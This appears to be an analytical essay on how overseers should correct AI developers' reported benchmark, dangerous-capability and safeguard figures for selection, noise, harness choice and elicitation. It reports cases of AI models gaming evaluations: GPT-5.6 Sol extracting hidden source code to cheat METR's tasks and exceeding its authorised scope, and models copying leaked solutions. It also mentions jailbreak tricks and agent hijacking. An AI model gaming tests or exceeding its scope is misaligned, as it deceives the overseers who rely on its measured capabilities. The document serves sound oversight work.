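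In the running example, suppose that a developer tests ten variants whose true values differ with a standard deviation of 5, the same as the test error. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 7.1, and the best one is on average 10.9 points above the family average. Half of that lead is real quality and the other half, 5.4 points, is luck, compared with 7.7 points of luck for the best of ten runs of an identical model. But the developer may claim the real half only for the variant that earned the score. If it releases another one, perhaps because the winner was too slow or too expensive to run, the full 10.9 points are excess.

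How the overseer should correct for selection depends on how closely the variants are related. *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) discusses the statistician Philip Dawid's argument that selection seems to make no difference to a Bayesian, someone who combines a prior with the evidence as above. If ten models were unrelated and the overseer had the same independent prior for each, she should estimate 82 for a model that scored 90, whether or not she knew it was the best of ten, because the other nine scores contain no information about it. When all ten scores come from one model, the lower nine are evidence about that model, and her estimate drops to 79.7.

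Variants built on one base model fall between these cases. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, suggests a hierarchical prior, which here would mean one distribution for the family's average quality and another for how far its members differ from that average. The estimate would then be between 79.7 and 82. Senn also finds it disturbing how much the answer depends on how the analyst specifies the prior. An overseer can hardly specify this one without the variants' unpublished scores.

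A series of small, sensible choices can inflate an overall result. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes someone who makes the better-looking choice in each of many situations and then overestimates the average result. A developer might run each of 20 tests with two sets of prompts and report the higher score each time. If each score has a random error of 5 points and the prompts make no real difference, the reported scores will be 2.8 points too high on average. Averaging the 20 scores reduces the random error to about 1 point, which makes the result look precise, but it doesn't reduce the 2.8-point bias.

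### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores language models using visitors' votes. Each visitor enters a prompt and votes for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Using records of about 2 million of these contests, the researchers found that a few companies could test many variants in private and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the site's separate vision leaderboard.

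They also tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The gap of 17 points between identical copies is about what chance would produce. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of each score is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 22 points too high. Any larger gain would have to come from real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that really differ, but they report the gain inconsistently,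 as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. They could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure what Meta gained. They acknowledge that most of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

A real difference in scores on one test may mean little for other tasks. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they saw only limited benefits on other tasks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards like Chatbot Arena's measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers rather than how well it performs on long and consequential work. Chatbot Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was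 the one a company offered to customers.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish the score of every variant and set a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time. Publishing every score would also solve most of the overseer's problem, because she would know how many variants the winner had beaten and could use the spread of the scores to help estimate how much of its lead was luck.

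### Zero failures

Shrinkage with normal errors works badly at the end of a scale. If a safeguard fails in none of 1,000 attempts, the observed variation is zero even though the true failure rate is still uncertain. The usual approach is to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible given the result. If the safeguard fails on each attempt with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 attempts. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as n is more than 30.

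A perfect record over 1,000 attempts is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of 0.3%. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability this way, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A claim of 99.99% needs about 30,000.

For the bound to hold, the attempts must also be independent and resemble those the safeguard will face. If the test team wrote 50 requests and paraphrased each 20 times, the number of independent attempts may be closer to 50 than to 1,000, and the upper bound closer to 6% than to 0.3%. If the team fixed each failure and then reran the same requests, a final count of zero failures doesn't bound the failure rate on new requests. Testing only in English, however many attempts are made, doesn't bound the failure rate for attacks in another language or by an attacker who studies the refusals and adapts.

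An overseer who wants a best estimate of the failure rate, rather than an upper bound, needs a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the estimate depends heavily on that prior when the number of failures is zero. Suppose that before the test she expected a failure rate of 1%. If she gives this expectation the weight of 100 earlier attempts, her estimate after 1,000 attempts without a failure is 1/1,100, or about 0.09%. If she gives it the weight of ten, her estimate is about 0.01%. The vaguer expectation leads to more trust in the safeguard because it already gave a high probability to rates very close to zero. She can't avoid the choice by claiming to have no opinion, since the standard priors for expressing ignorance also lead to different answers here.

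Using the upper bound to be safe can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. Winkler and his colleagues' best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. An overseer could make the same mistake by assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a misuse alarm that has never gone off wrongly. She would then be too quick to dismiss the first real alarm. Winkler's team recommends keeping the whole range of plausible rates and using whichever summary fits the decision.

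### When to believe an extreme score and when to ignore it

The estimate of 82 assumes that the overseer's prior uncertainty and the test error both follow normal distributions. Together, these distributions imply that reports will vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so she should see a figure of 90 or more about once in 6,000 reports. After such an improbable report, she has to consider whether the normal distributions were wrong.

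If the model's ability and the test's error are both normally distributed, the best explanation for a score 40 points above expectation is always a mix of the two. A model 32 points better than expected with 8 points of luck is more plausible than 40 points of either alone, because the log-probability of a deviation falls with the square of its size. Distributions with heavier tails give extreme values more probability, so one huge deviation can be more plausible than two fairly large ones. The overseer then has to decide whether it occurred in the model or in the test.

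Bayesian statisticians have worked out conditions under which a growing conflict between prior and data leads to the complete rejection of one of them. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian robustness modeling using regularly varying distributions*, trace this work to a 1973 paper by Dawid and a series by O'Hagan from 1979 to 1990. If errors have heavier tails than true values, the estimate eventually returns to the prior as the report becomes more extreme, so the reader should almost ignore a sufficiently extreme report. If true values have the heavier tails, the estimate moves ever closer to the report, so the reader should believe it almost completely.

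O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review the proofs and warn that they fall far short of covering models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. An overseer can use this work to determine the direction of the correction, but she needs her own numbers to estimate its size.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the test is broken and may give any score from 0 to 100 regardless of the model. There is also a 2% chance that the model is a real jump in capability, so its true value could be anywhere on that scale. Otherwise, the earlier assumptions hold.

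| What the overseer allows for | Estimate after a report of 70 | After 80 | After 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise only | 66 | 74 | 82 |
| Noise and broken tests | 66 | 70 | 57 |
| Noise and real jumps | 66 | 75 | 88 |
| Noise, broken tests and real jumps | 66 | 71 | 71 |

These rare events make almost no difference to the estimate when the reported score is 70, but they determine it when the score is 90. An overseer who considers only broken tests should lower her estimate from 70 to 57 when the reported score rises from 80 to 90.

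If she allows for both, the estimate of 71 is a poor guide to action because few of the likely values are near it. After a report of 90, there is a 44% chance that the test was broken, in which case the model is probably around 50, and a 43% chance of a real jump to around 90. If stronger security is needed above 75, her estimate is below the threshold even though there is about a 55% chance that the true value is above it.

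New training methods have produced sudden gains that outsiders later confirmed, and developers have also published scores from tests with leaked questions or faulty grading. A very extreme report barely changes the odds of a real jump versus a broken test, so a reader needs to know which is more common for that kind of figure.

For safeguard figures, errors probably have the heavier tail. A test that misses a whole class of attack can show zero failures for a safeguard that anyone who knows the attack can defeat. Errors probably also have the heavier tail for danger scores far below expectation, because a wrong setting in the harness (the software that runs the model during a test) can reduce any model's score to almost nothing. Very high scores on hard tasks are more difficult to produce by accident, at least if someone has read a sample of the successful solutions. For these scores, neither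 tail is clearly heavier, and an overseer who always treats extreme scores as mistakes will miss real jumps in capability.

A second test can usually show whether the first was broken. Suppose the model also takes a test of the same skill with different questions and a different grading script, and this test has the same error and the same 2% chance of being broken. If the model scores 85, the probability that the first test was broken falls from 44% to less than 1%. If it scores 55, that probability rises to about 99%. This works only if the two tests can fail separately. If both sets of questions leaked into the training data, a second high score is very weak evidence that the first was accurate.

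### What to ask the developer

The overseer can't make any of these corrections from the score alone. She should ask the developer how many times it ran the test and what score each run got, including runs it abandoned. She also needs to know how many variants it tested, what each scored, and whether it will release the one that got the published score. The useful sample size is the number of independent questions or attacks, with paraphrases counted once.

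She should also ask how many attempts the model had at each task. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. Both figures are accurate. The 89% figure applies to a programmer who can check every answer, while someone who has to rely on the first answer should expect 20%. An attacker can often keep trying, so a danger score based on a single attempt may be far too low even without any bad luck or weak prompting.

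Excluding items can raise a score as much as selection does. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks. The developer examines the 20 failures, finds that 11 of the tasks were faulty, and drops them. The score becomes 80 out of 89, or about 90%. The developer may be right about all 11, but if it looked only at the failures, it will have missed any faulty tasks on which the grading script accepted a wrong answer. In a safeguard test, dropping the only failure in 1,000 attempts lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.47% to 0.3%. The overseer should ask how many items were excluded, whether the developer chose them before it saw the results, and what the score would be with every excluded item counted as a failure.

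## How developers' figures have compared with independent measurements

To apply these corrections, an overseer needs realistic values for them, such as how far developers' figures usually exceed independent measurements. She can get some from cases where an outsider tested the same model, but these are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for presenting published test results, covers 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. For 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a score. Only 180 had scores from both the developer and an outsider.

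### Outsiders who repeated the same test

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks on other organisations' models, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with its own measurements. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves, and the eighth, for Mistral's model, came from a third party. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference was only 1.1 points.

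Epoch AI found none of the differences statistically significant and concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. A gap had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant, so the test could easily have missed developers routinely adding a point or two. But that would hardly matter to an overseer, since the average score of OpenAI's gpt-oss model on the same questions ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch varied only the prompt and the randomness setting.

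In four more cases, an outside evaluator reported reproducing the developer's figure. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score for its V4 Pro model. CAISI also reproduced the scores that Z.ai, another Chinese company, reported for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 on a coding benchmark (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

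These reproductions are weaker evidence than they look, because the evaluators used the developer's figure to check that they had set up their own test correctly. If they had got a lower score, they would presumably have looked for a mistake in their setup and tried again. The reproductions show that the developer's figure is attainable, but not that evaluators who had not seen it would have got the same result.

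A larger comparison, hosted by the AI safety research programme SPAR, found an average gap of 5.0 points and no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. It used a language model to match scores from three databases, and SPAR's *How We Built This* mentions an audit that found 27 problems with the method. The same page describes a gap of 0.2 points, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, as typical of the mean, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

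One of the larger gaps on record is for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the difference to settings but found it hard to identify which ones, because those who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts.

The other large gap involves an extreme figure that OpenAI announced in December 2024, when it said its o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. No other model managed more than about 2% at the time. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing power, and OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score that matched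 Epoch's. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and funded the benchmark, which gave Epoch some reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

The table lists both figures for each of the ten pairs, followed by two claims about a model's overall standing. The company Artificial Analysis tested MiMo-V2-Flash, CAISI tested the last two models, and Epoch made the other outside measurements.

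| Model and test | Developer's figure | Outside figure | Date | Gap | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPQA Diamond | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2025 | +1.2 | Noise or settings |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPQA Diamond | 74.9% | 73.2% | 2025 | +1.7 | Noise or settings |
| DeepSeek R1, GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 71.7% | 2025 | −0.2 | Noise or settings |
| Llama 4 Maverick, GPQA Diamond | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2025 | +2.8 | Noise or settings |
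| Grok 4, GPQA Diamond | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2025 | +0.5 | Noise or settings |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2025 | +1.6 | Noise or settings |
| Qwen 3, GPQA Diamond | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2025 | +0.4 | Noise or settings |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, GPQA Diamond | 83.7% | 83.5% | By March 2026 | +0.2 | Noise or settings |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% | 2024 | +10 | Settings |
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | December 2024, April 2025 | About +15 | More computing power in the developer's test |
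| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | Level with models 2 months old | Level with a model 8 months old | April 2026 | 6 months | Different benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, overall | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Similar to GPT-5.2 | June and July 2026 | Developer higher | Different benchmarks |

Counting the four reproductions, outsiders repeated a developer's test 14 times, and their score differed from the developer's by more than 3 points only twice. But 11 of the 14 repeats used GPQA Diamond, which is cheap to run and involves no tools, so they provide little evidence about more complicated tests.

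Someone who knew only the cases that made the news would expect much larger gaps. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported the FrontierMath discrepancy within four days, but a one-point difference on GPQA Diamond isn't newsworthy. Suppose the gaps between developers' and outsiders' figures are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the press covers only gaps of more than 10 points in the developer's favour. About 2% of comparisons would make the news, with an average gap of about 12 points.

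Developers may also be most careful about figures that anyone can check. Outsiders could download the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and run them themselves, and they could rent access to most of the others. An overseer can't assume that developers took the same care with a private test of an unreleased model.

### Accurate scores on favourable tests

A developer can report every score accurately and still make its model seem more capable than it is. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, but its tests showed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

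The difference came from which benchmarks each side used. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 by 1 to 5 points on three sets of competition mathematics problems and trailed it by one point on GPQA Diamond. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek V4 also trailed by 14 points on a set of hacking challenges and by 17 on a partly secret test of abstract reasoning.

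CAISI combined its results using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Opus 4.6 got a rating of 999 and DeepSeek V4 got 800. That gap means DeepSeek V4 has about a third of Opus 4.6's odds of solving any given task. If Opus 4.6 had an even chance at a task, DeepSeek V4 would solve it about 24% of the time.

The gap between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's could have arisen without DeepSeek hiding its worst results. DeepSeek could not have reported a PortBench score, because CAISI keeps that test private. A model may also score higher on public benchmarks if its developer has trained it on similar questions, or DeepSeek V4 may be weaker at long practical tasks. CAISI chose its overall set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked that set to suit them, but as an American agency comparing Chinese models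 with American ones, it is not disinterested either.

Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that this was probably true. Z.ai also placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it at 42% on PortBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI rated its overall capabilities close to those of GPT-5.2, a model released half a year earlier.

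### How much the harness changes a score

The same organization made both measurements in the largest difference on record between two careful measurements of one model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. In September 2026 its creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the test in two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

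The first, called the Standard harness, gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories. Astra scored 62.7% without these features at maximum reasoning effort, and 96.7% with them even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none.

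Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. With both models on the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol rather than 13 times. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), from OpenAI, had already reported that features similar to those used for Astra tripled Sol's score. If the same increase applies to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23% with the features on, against Astra's 99.9%. Astra's improvement over Sol is very large in all of these comparisons, so a reader who dismissed its result as a product of the harness would have missed a real improvement.

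An overseer should use the 62.7% score to compare developers, because other companies' models were tested in the same harness. To judge what someone could do with Astra and the features OpenAI built for it, she should use the 99.9% score.

A gap between a developer's score and an outside evaluator's doesn't necessarily mean the developer inflated its figure, because the harness also affects scores. CAISI scored the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking at 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone can alter Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15%, and GPT-5's by up to 11%. CAISI warns that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

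Most mistakes an outside evaluator can make will lower a model's score. Epoch found that some companies hosting open models cut answers short or returned errors, which an evaluator may count as failures. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a customer-service test differed by 23 points depending on which interface the evaluator used. Some of Anthropic's newer models also refuse certain requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks to an older model, so the final score combined results from both models.

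Independent measurements also differ from each other. CAISI's report of July 8, 2026 scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, with an error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same model 24%. An overseer who treats an independent figure as exact will blame developers for some of this variation.

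### When both sides use a faulty test

An independent measurement that repeats a faulty test will reproduce its faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly because the grading tests demanded something that the task description left out. A model could therefore fail these 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, despite a correct solution.

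OpenAI also found that scores are too high because models have been trained on benchmark material. Every leading model it examined had seen some of the tasks or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that was missing from the task description but needed to pass the hidden tests, and correctly identified the software release that introduced it. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, so remembered answers could raise a score by as much as half a year of progress.

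OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249.

Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score only about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. On others, the model may have guessed the missing requirement or found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already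 dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Center for AI Safety's reproduction of GPT-5.4's results therefore confirms that OpenAI reported its test run accurately, but not that the model is as capable as its score suggests.

A leak of this kind also helped produce an extreme score for IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The Decoder reports that a developer traced the result to a test environment that contained the projects' later history, which the model exploited.

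METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, faced a harder version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different results depending on how it scored these attempts:

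| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest result is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while discarding them left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. Breaking into a test environment also gives an overseer worried about hacking evidence of the model's skill, even if it earns no credit for the task.

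METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. This outside judgment therefore depends in part on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change any of its conclusions.

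### Missing comparisons for danger scores and safeguards

None of the 14 repeated tests concerned a danger score or a safeguard figure. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or resistance to agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of the model. CAISI measured all three but had no results from Z.ai to compare with its own. To judge a developer's danger scores and safeguard figures, an overseer has to reason from how much the testing method changes the result.

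Elicitation alone can change scores substantially. When CAISI ran mathematics tests on GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On ARC-AGI-3, two settings tripled Sol's score. Developers have less reason to look for prompts and settings that raise scores on dangerous-capability tests than on capability tests like these.

A developer that runs too few attempts can miss a danger completely. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, but in one attempt it completed all of them. If its true success rate is 10%, a developer that ran three attempts would have a 73% chance of seeing no complete attack, and could honestly report none.

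Outside evaluators can also fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, especially if they test the public version with its safeguards on. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its guardrails, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the harness. CAISI also switched off system-level safeguards when it measured the capabilities of closed American models. Without this kind of access, outside evaluators can easily get a danger score that matches a developer's low figure only because their tests missed what the model can do.

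Safeguard figures depend just as much on the choice of attack. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's overtly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI tried published tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks in ten longer tasks. A developer that ran only the first test could truthfully report good protection against misuse. Similarly, none of the published hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but when a system kept refining its attacks, the model withstood fewer rounds than closed American models did.

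In its launch material for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model went beyond its authorised scope in 0% of cases when given difficult or impossible tasks in a test OpenAI had built. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, so the comparison is fair only if Astra also ran without them. If the test had 100 independent cases, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI also designed the test in response to an incident involving its own models, so it knew which behaviour to train away, and the result may not carry over to other ways of exceeding a task's limits.

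### What discount these cases support

The record supports almost no discount for dishonesty when a developer reports a capability score on an established public benchmark and discloses the settings. The median gap in the ten pairs is 1.4 points. The average is 3.3, mostly because of the two large gaps. If a developer doesn't disclose its settings or how much computing power it used, the gap could be 10 or 15 points. Taking that much off every such score would be too harsh, because the two large gaps are the kind most likely to attract attention.

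A claim that a model equals a particular rival needs a larger discount, because the developer chooses the benchmarks. DeepSeek's results made its model look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did. An overseer could start by discounting such a claim by about six months, then remove the discount if the model does equally well on tests its developer couldn't train on. The evidence is limited, since both cases compare Chinese companies' figures with those of the same American institute.

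The record doesn't justify discounting a capability score further just because it is extreme. Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was very large in either harness. OpenAI's o3 figure was too high for the product customers received, but an overseer who replaced it with 10% would have underestimated what the company could already do with more computing power. IQuest-Coder's score deserved a heavy discount because answers had leaked into the test, which an overseer could have discovered by checking a sample of the model's solutions.

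Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities need an upward correction, but not by a fixed number of points. Suppose a developer reports 20% on a hacking test, and a score above 50% would require stronger security. If better elicitation would add 15 points, the model would score 35% and stay below the threshold. If it would triple the score, as it did for Sol on ARC-AGI-3, the model would exceed the threshold at 60%. An overseer who can't tell which correction is closer to the truth should not treat the reported 20% as evidence that the model is safely below the threshold.

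She has no outside comparisons for setting an average discount on safeguard figures. GLM-5.2's results show that good protection against one kind of request may be only weak evidence of good protection against another.

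## What experiments show about large claims and how they are read

Without outside measurements, an overseer's estimate of how well a safeguard works depends on her own sense of how people exaggerate, which may be biased. One idea about behaviour in laboratory experiments is that readers disbelieve high reports more than the evidence warrants. Another is that senders make the largest claims less often than would benefit them. If both held for overseers and developers, she should discount extreme figures less than she is inclined to.

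A single experiment could test both ideas by letting senders inflate a number at a known cost and asking receivers to estimate the true number. The experimenter would compare these estimates with the Bayesian estimate, given how the senders actually behaved, and work out which claims would have earned the senders most. A literature search found no experiment that does all of this. The closest, *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), recorded receivers' choices between two actions instead of their estimates.

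### A game in which larger lies cost more

Albertazzi and colleagues recruited 192 students at the University of Trento, who played 30 rounds online in groups of three. In each round a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero (standard deviation 25). Two players, the senders, saw the number. The third, the decision-maker, guessed whether it was positive or negative, and earned 600 points for a right guess and 200 for a wrong one.

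Half of the students played a version in which only one sender could report. That sender earned 1,200 points if the decision-maker guessed "positive" and 400 if she guessed "negative", whatever the truth was. Senders could report any number in the range, but they paid 25/3 points for each unit of difference between the report and the true number. A hundred points were worth one euro.

A sender gained 800 points by persuading the decision-maker, and would lose more than that by lying by more than 96 units. In the most informative equilibrium of this game, decision-makers believe only reports of 96 or more, because a sender with a negative number would lose more points by sending one than persuasion could gain. Even senders with a positive number below 96 then have to exaggerate to be believed. One who drew 20 must report 96 and loses 633 points by doing so. In the least informative equilibrium,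 decision-makers believe reports of 48 or more, and everyone who drew a number between −48 and 48 reports 48. Senders with a negative number then claim a positive one 95% of the time.

The students did neither. When senders drew a negative number, they claimed a positive one 39% of the time. Across all rounds, 56.5% of reports were exactly true, and the false ones overstated the number by about 22 units on average. Too few reports reached 96 for the researchers to estimate how decision-makers responded to them.

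Senders would have earned more points by lying more often. Decision-makers guessed "positive" after 79.5% of positive reports and 14% of other reports. Claiming a positive number therefore raised a sender's chance of winning the extra 800 points by 65.5 percentage points, worth 524 points on average. A sender who drew −20, a typical negative number, would lose 175 points by reporting 1 but could expect a net gain of 349. If decision-makers accepted small positive reports about as often as larger ones, a lie of this kind would have raised a sender's expected earnings after nearly every negative draw. Senders passed up the chance to lie this way 61% of the time.

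The students made too few favourable claims to maximise their profit, but they were probably right to avoid extreme ones. Albertazzi and colleagues estimate that decision-makers guessed "positive" after 75% of reports of 48 or more, no higher than the rate for positive reports in general. A sender who reported 48 instead of 1 spent another 392 points without becoming more likely to be believed.

A developer that only has to pass a threshold is in a similar position, since reporting a figure far above the threshold brings it no further benefit. A developer that wants customers or headlines gains from every additional point, and the Trento game does not show how often such a developer would make the largest claims.

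### Which reports the decision-makers believed

Because the senders held back from lying, their favourable reports were true about 71% of the time, compared with 51% if they had lied as often as in the least informative equilibrium. A reader who assumed that senders only maximise their earnings could therefore have underestimated how reliable these reports were by 20 percentage points.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of what the decision-makers lost by doubting reports. The table assumes that positive and negative numbers were equally common.

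| Number drawn | Sender's report | Rounds out of 100 | Right guesses | Right guesses if the decision-maker had always followed the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 47.5 | 39.5 | 47.5 |
| Negative | Positive | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Negative | Negative | 30.5 | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Positive | Negative | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 71.8 | 78 |

Decision-makers would have done better by believing the sign of every report. Doubting positive reports lost them 8 right guesses and gained them 5.7, a net loss of 2.3. Senders wanted a guess of "positive" and had almost no reason to falsely report a negative number, yet decision-makers rejected 14% of negative reports. This did more damage than doubting the self-serving positive reports, because it lost them 4.3 right guesses and gained them only 0.4, a net loss of 3.9.

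Some of these rejections may be careless, since students who occasionally click at random will reject reports of both kinds. If their rate of random error is roughly 14%, then rejecting 20.5% of positive reports shows only a little real suspicion.

Albertazzi and colleagues conclude that decision-makers were sometimes too sceptical and sometimes too trusting. They compare the students with the equilibria, in which decision-makers always believe reports above a certain level and never believe reports below it. The students guessed "positive" after about 57% of reports below 48, which is too trusting by that standard. But a small positive report from someone who usually tells the truth is fairly good evidence that the number is positive, so much of this trust was probably sensible.

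The first row of the table also shows that suspicion harms candid senders. In about 8 rounds out of 100, the number was positive, the sender said so, and the decision-maker guessed "negative". As Bertomeu and Cheynel point out, a literally true message can mislead a receiver who expects exaggeration.

### Why people stop short of the largest lie

People also lie less than they could, even when nobody can catch them. In a well-known experiment, participants roll a die privately and earn more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average 3.5, so the experimenter can tell how much the group lied without knowing who did. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) cites a meta-analysis by Abeler and others, which found that participants in such experiments collected only about 25% of what they could have gained by lying. If the payment equals the number reported, that is an average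 report of about 4.1, when everyone could have reported 6.

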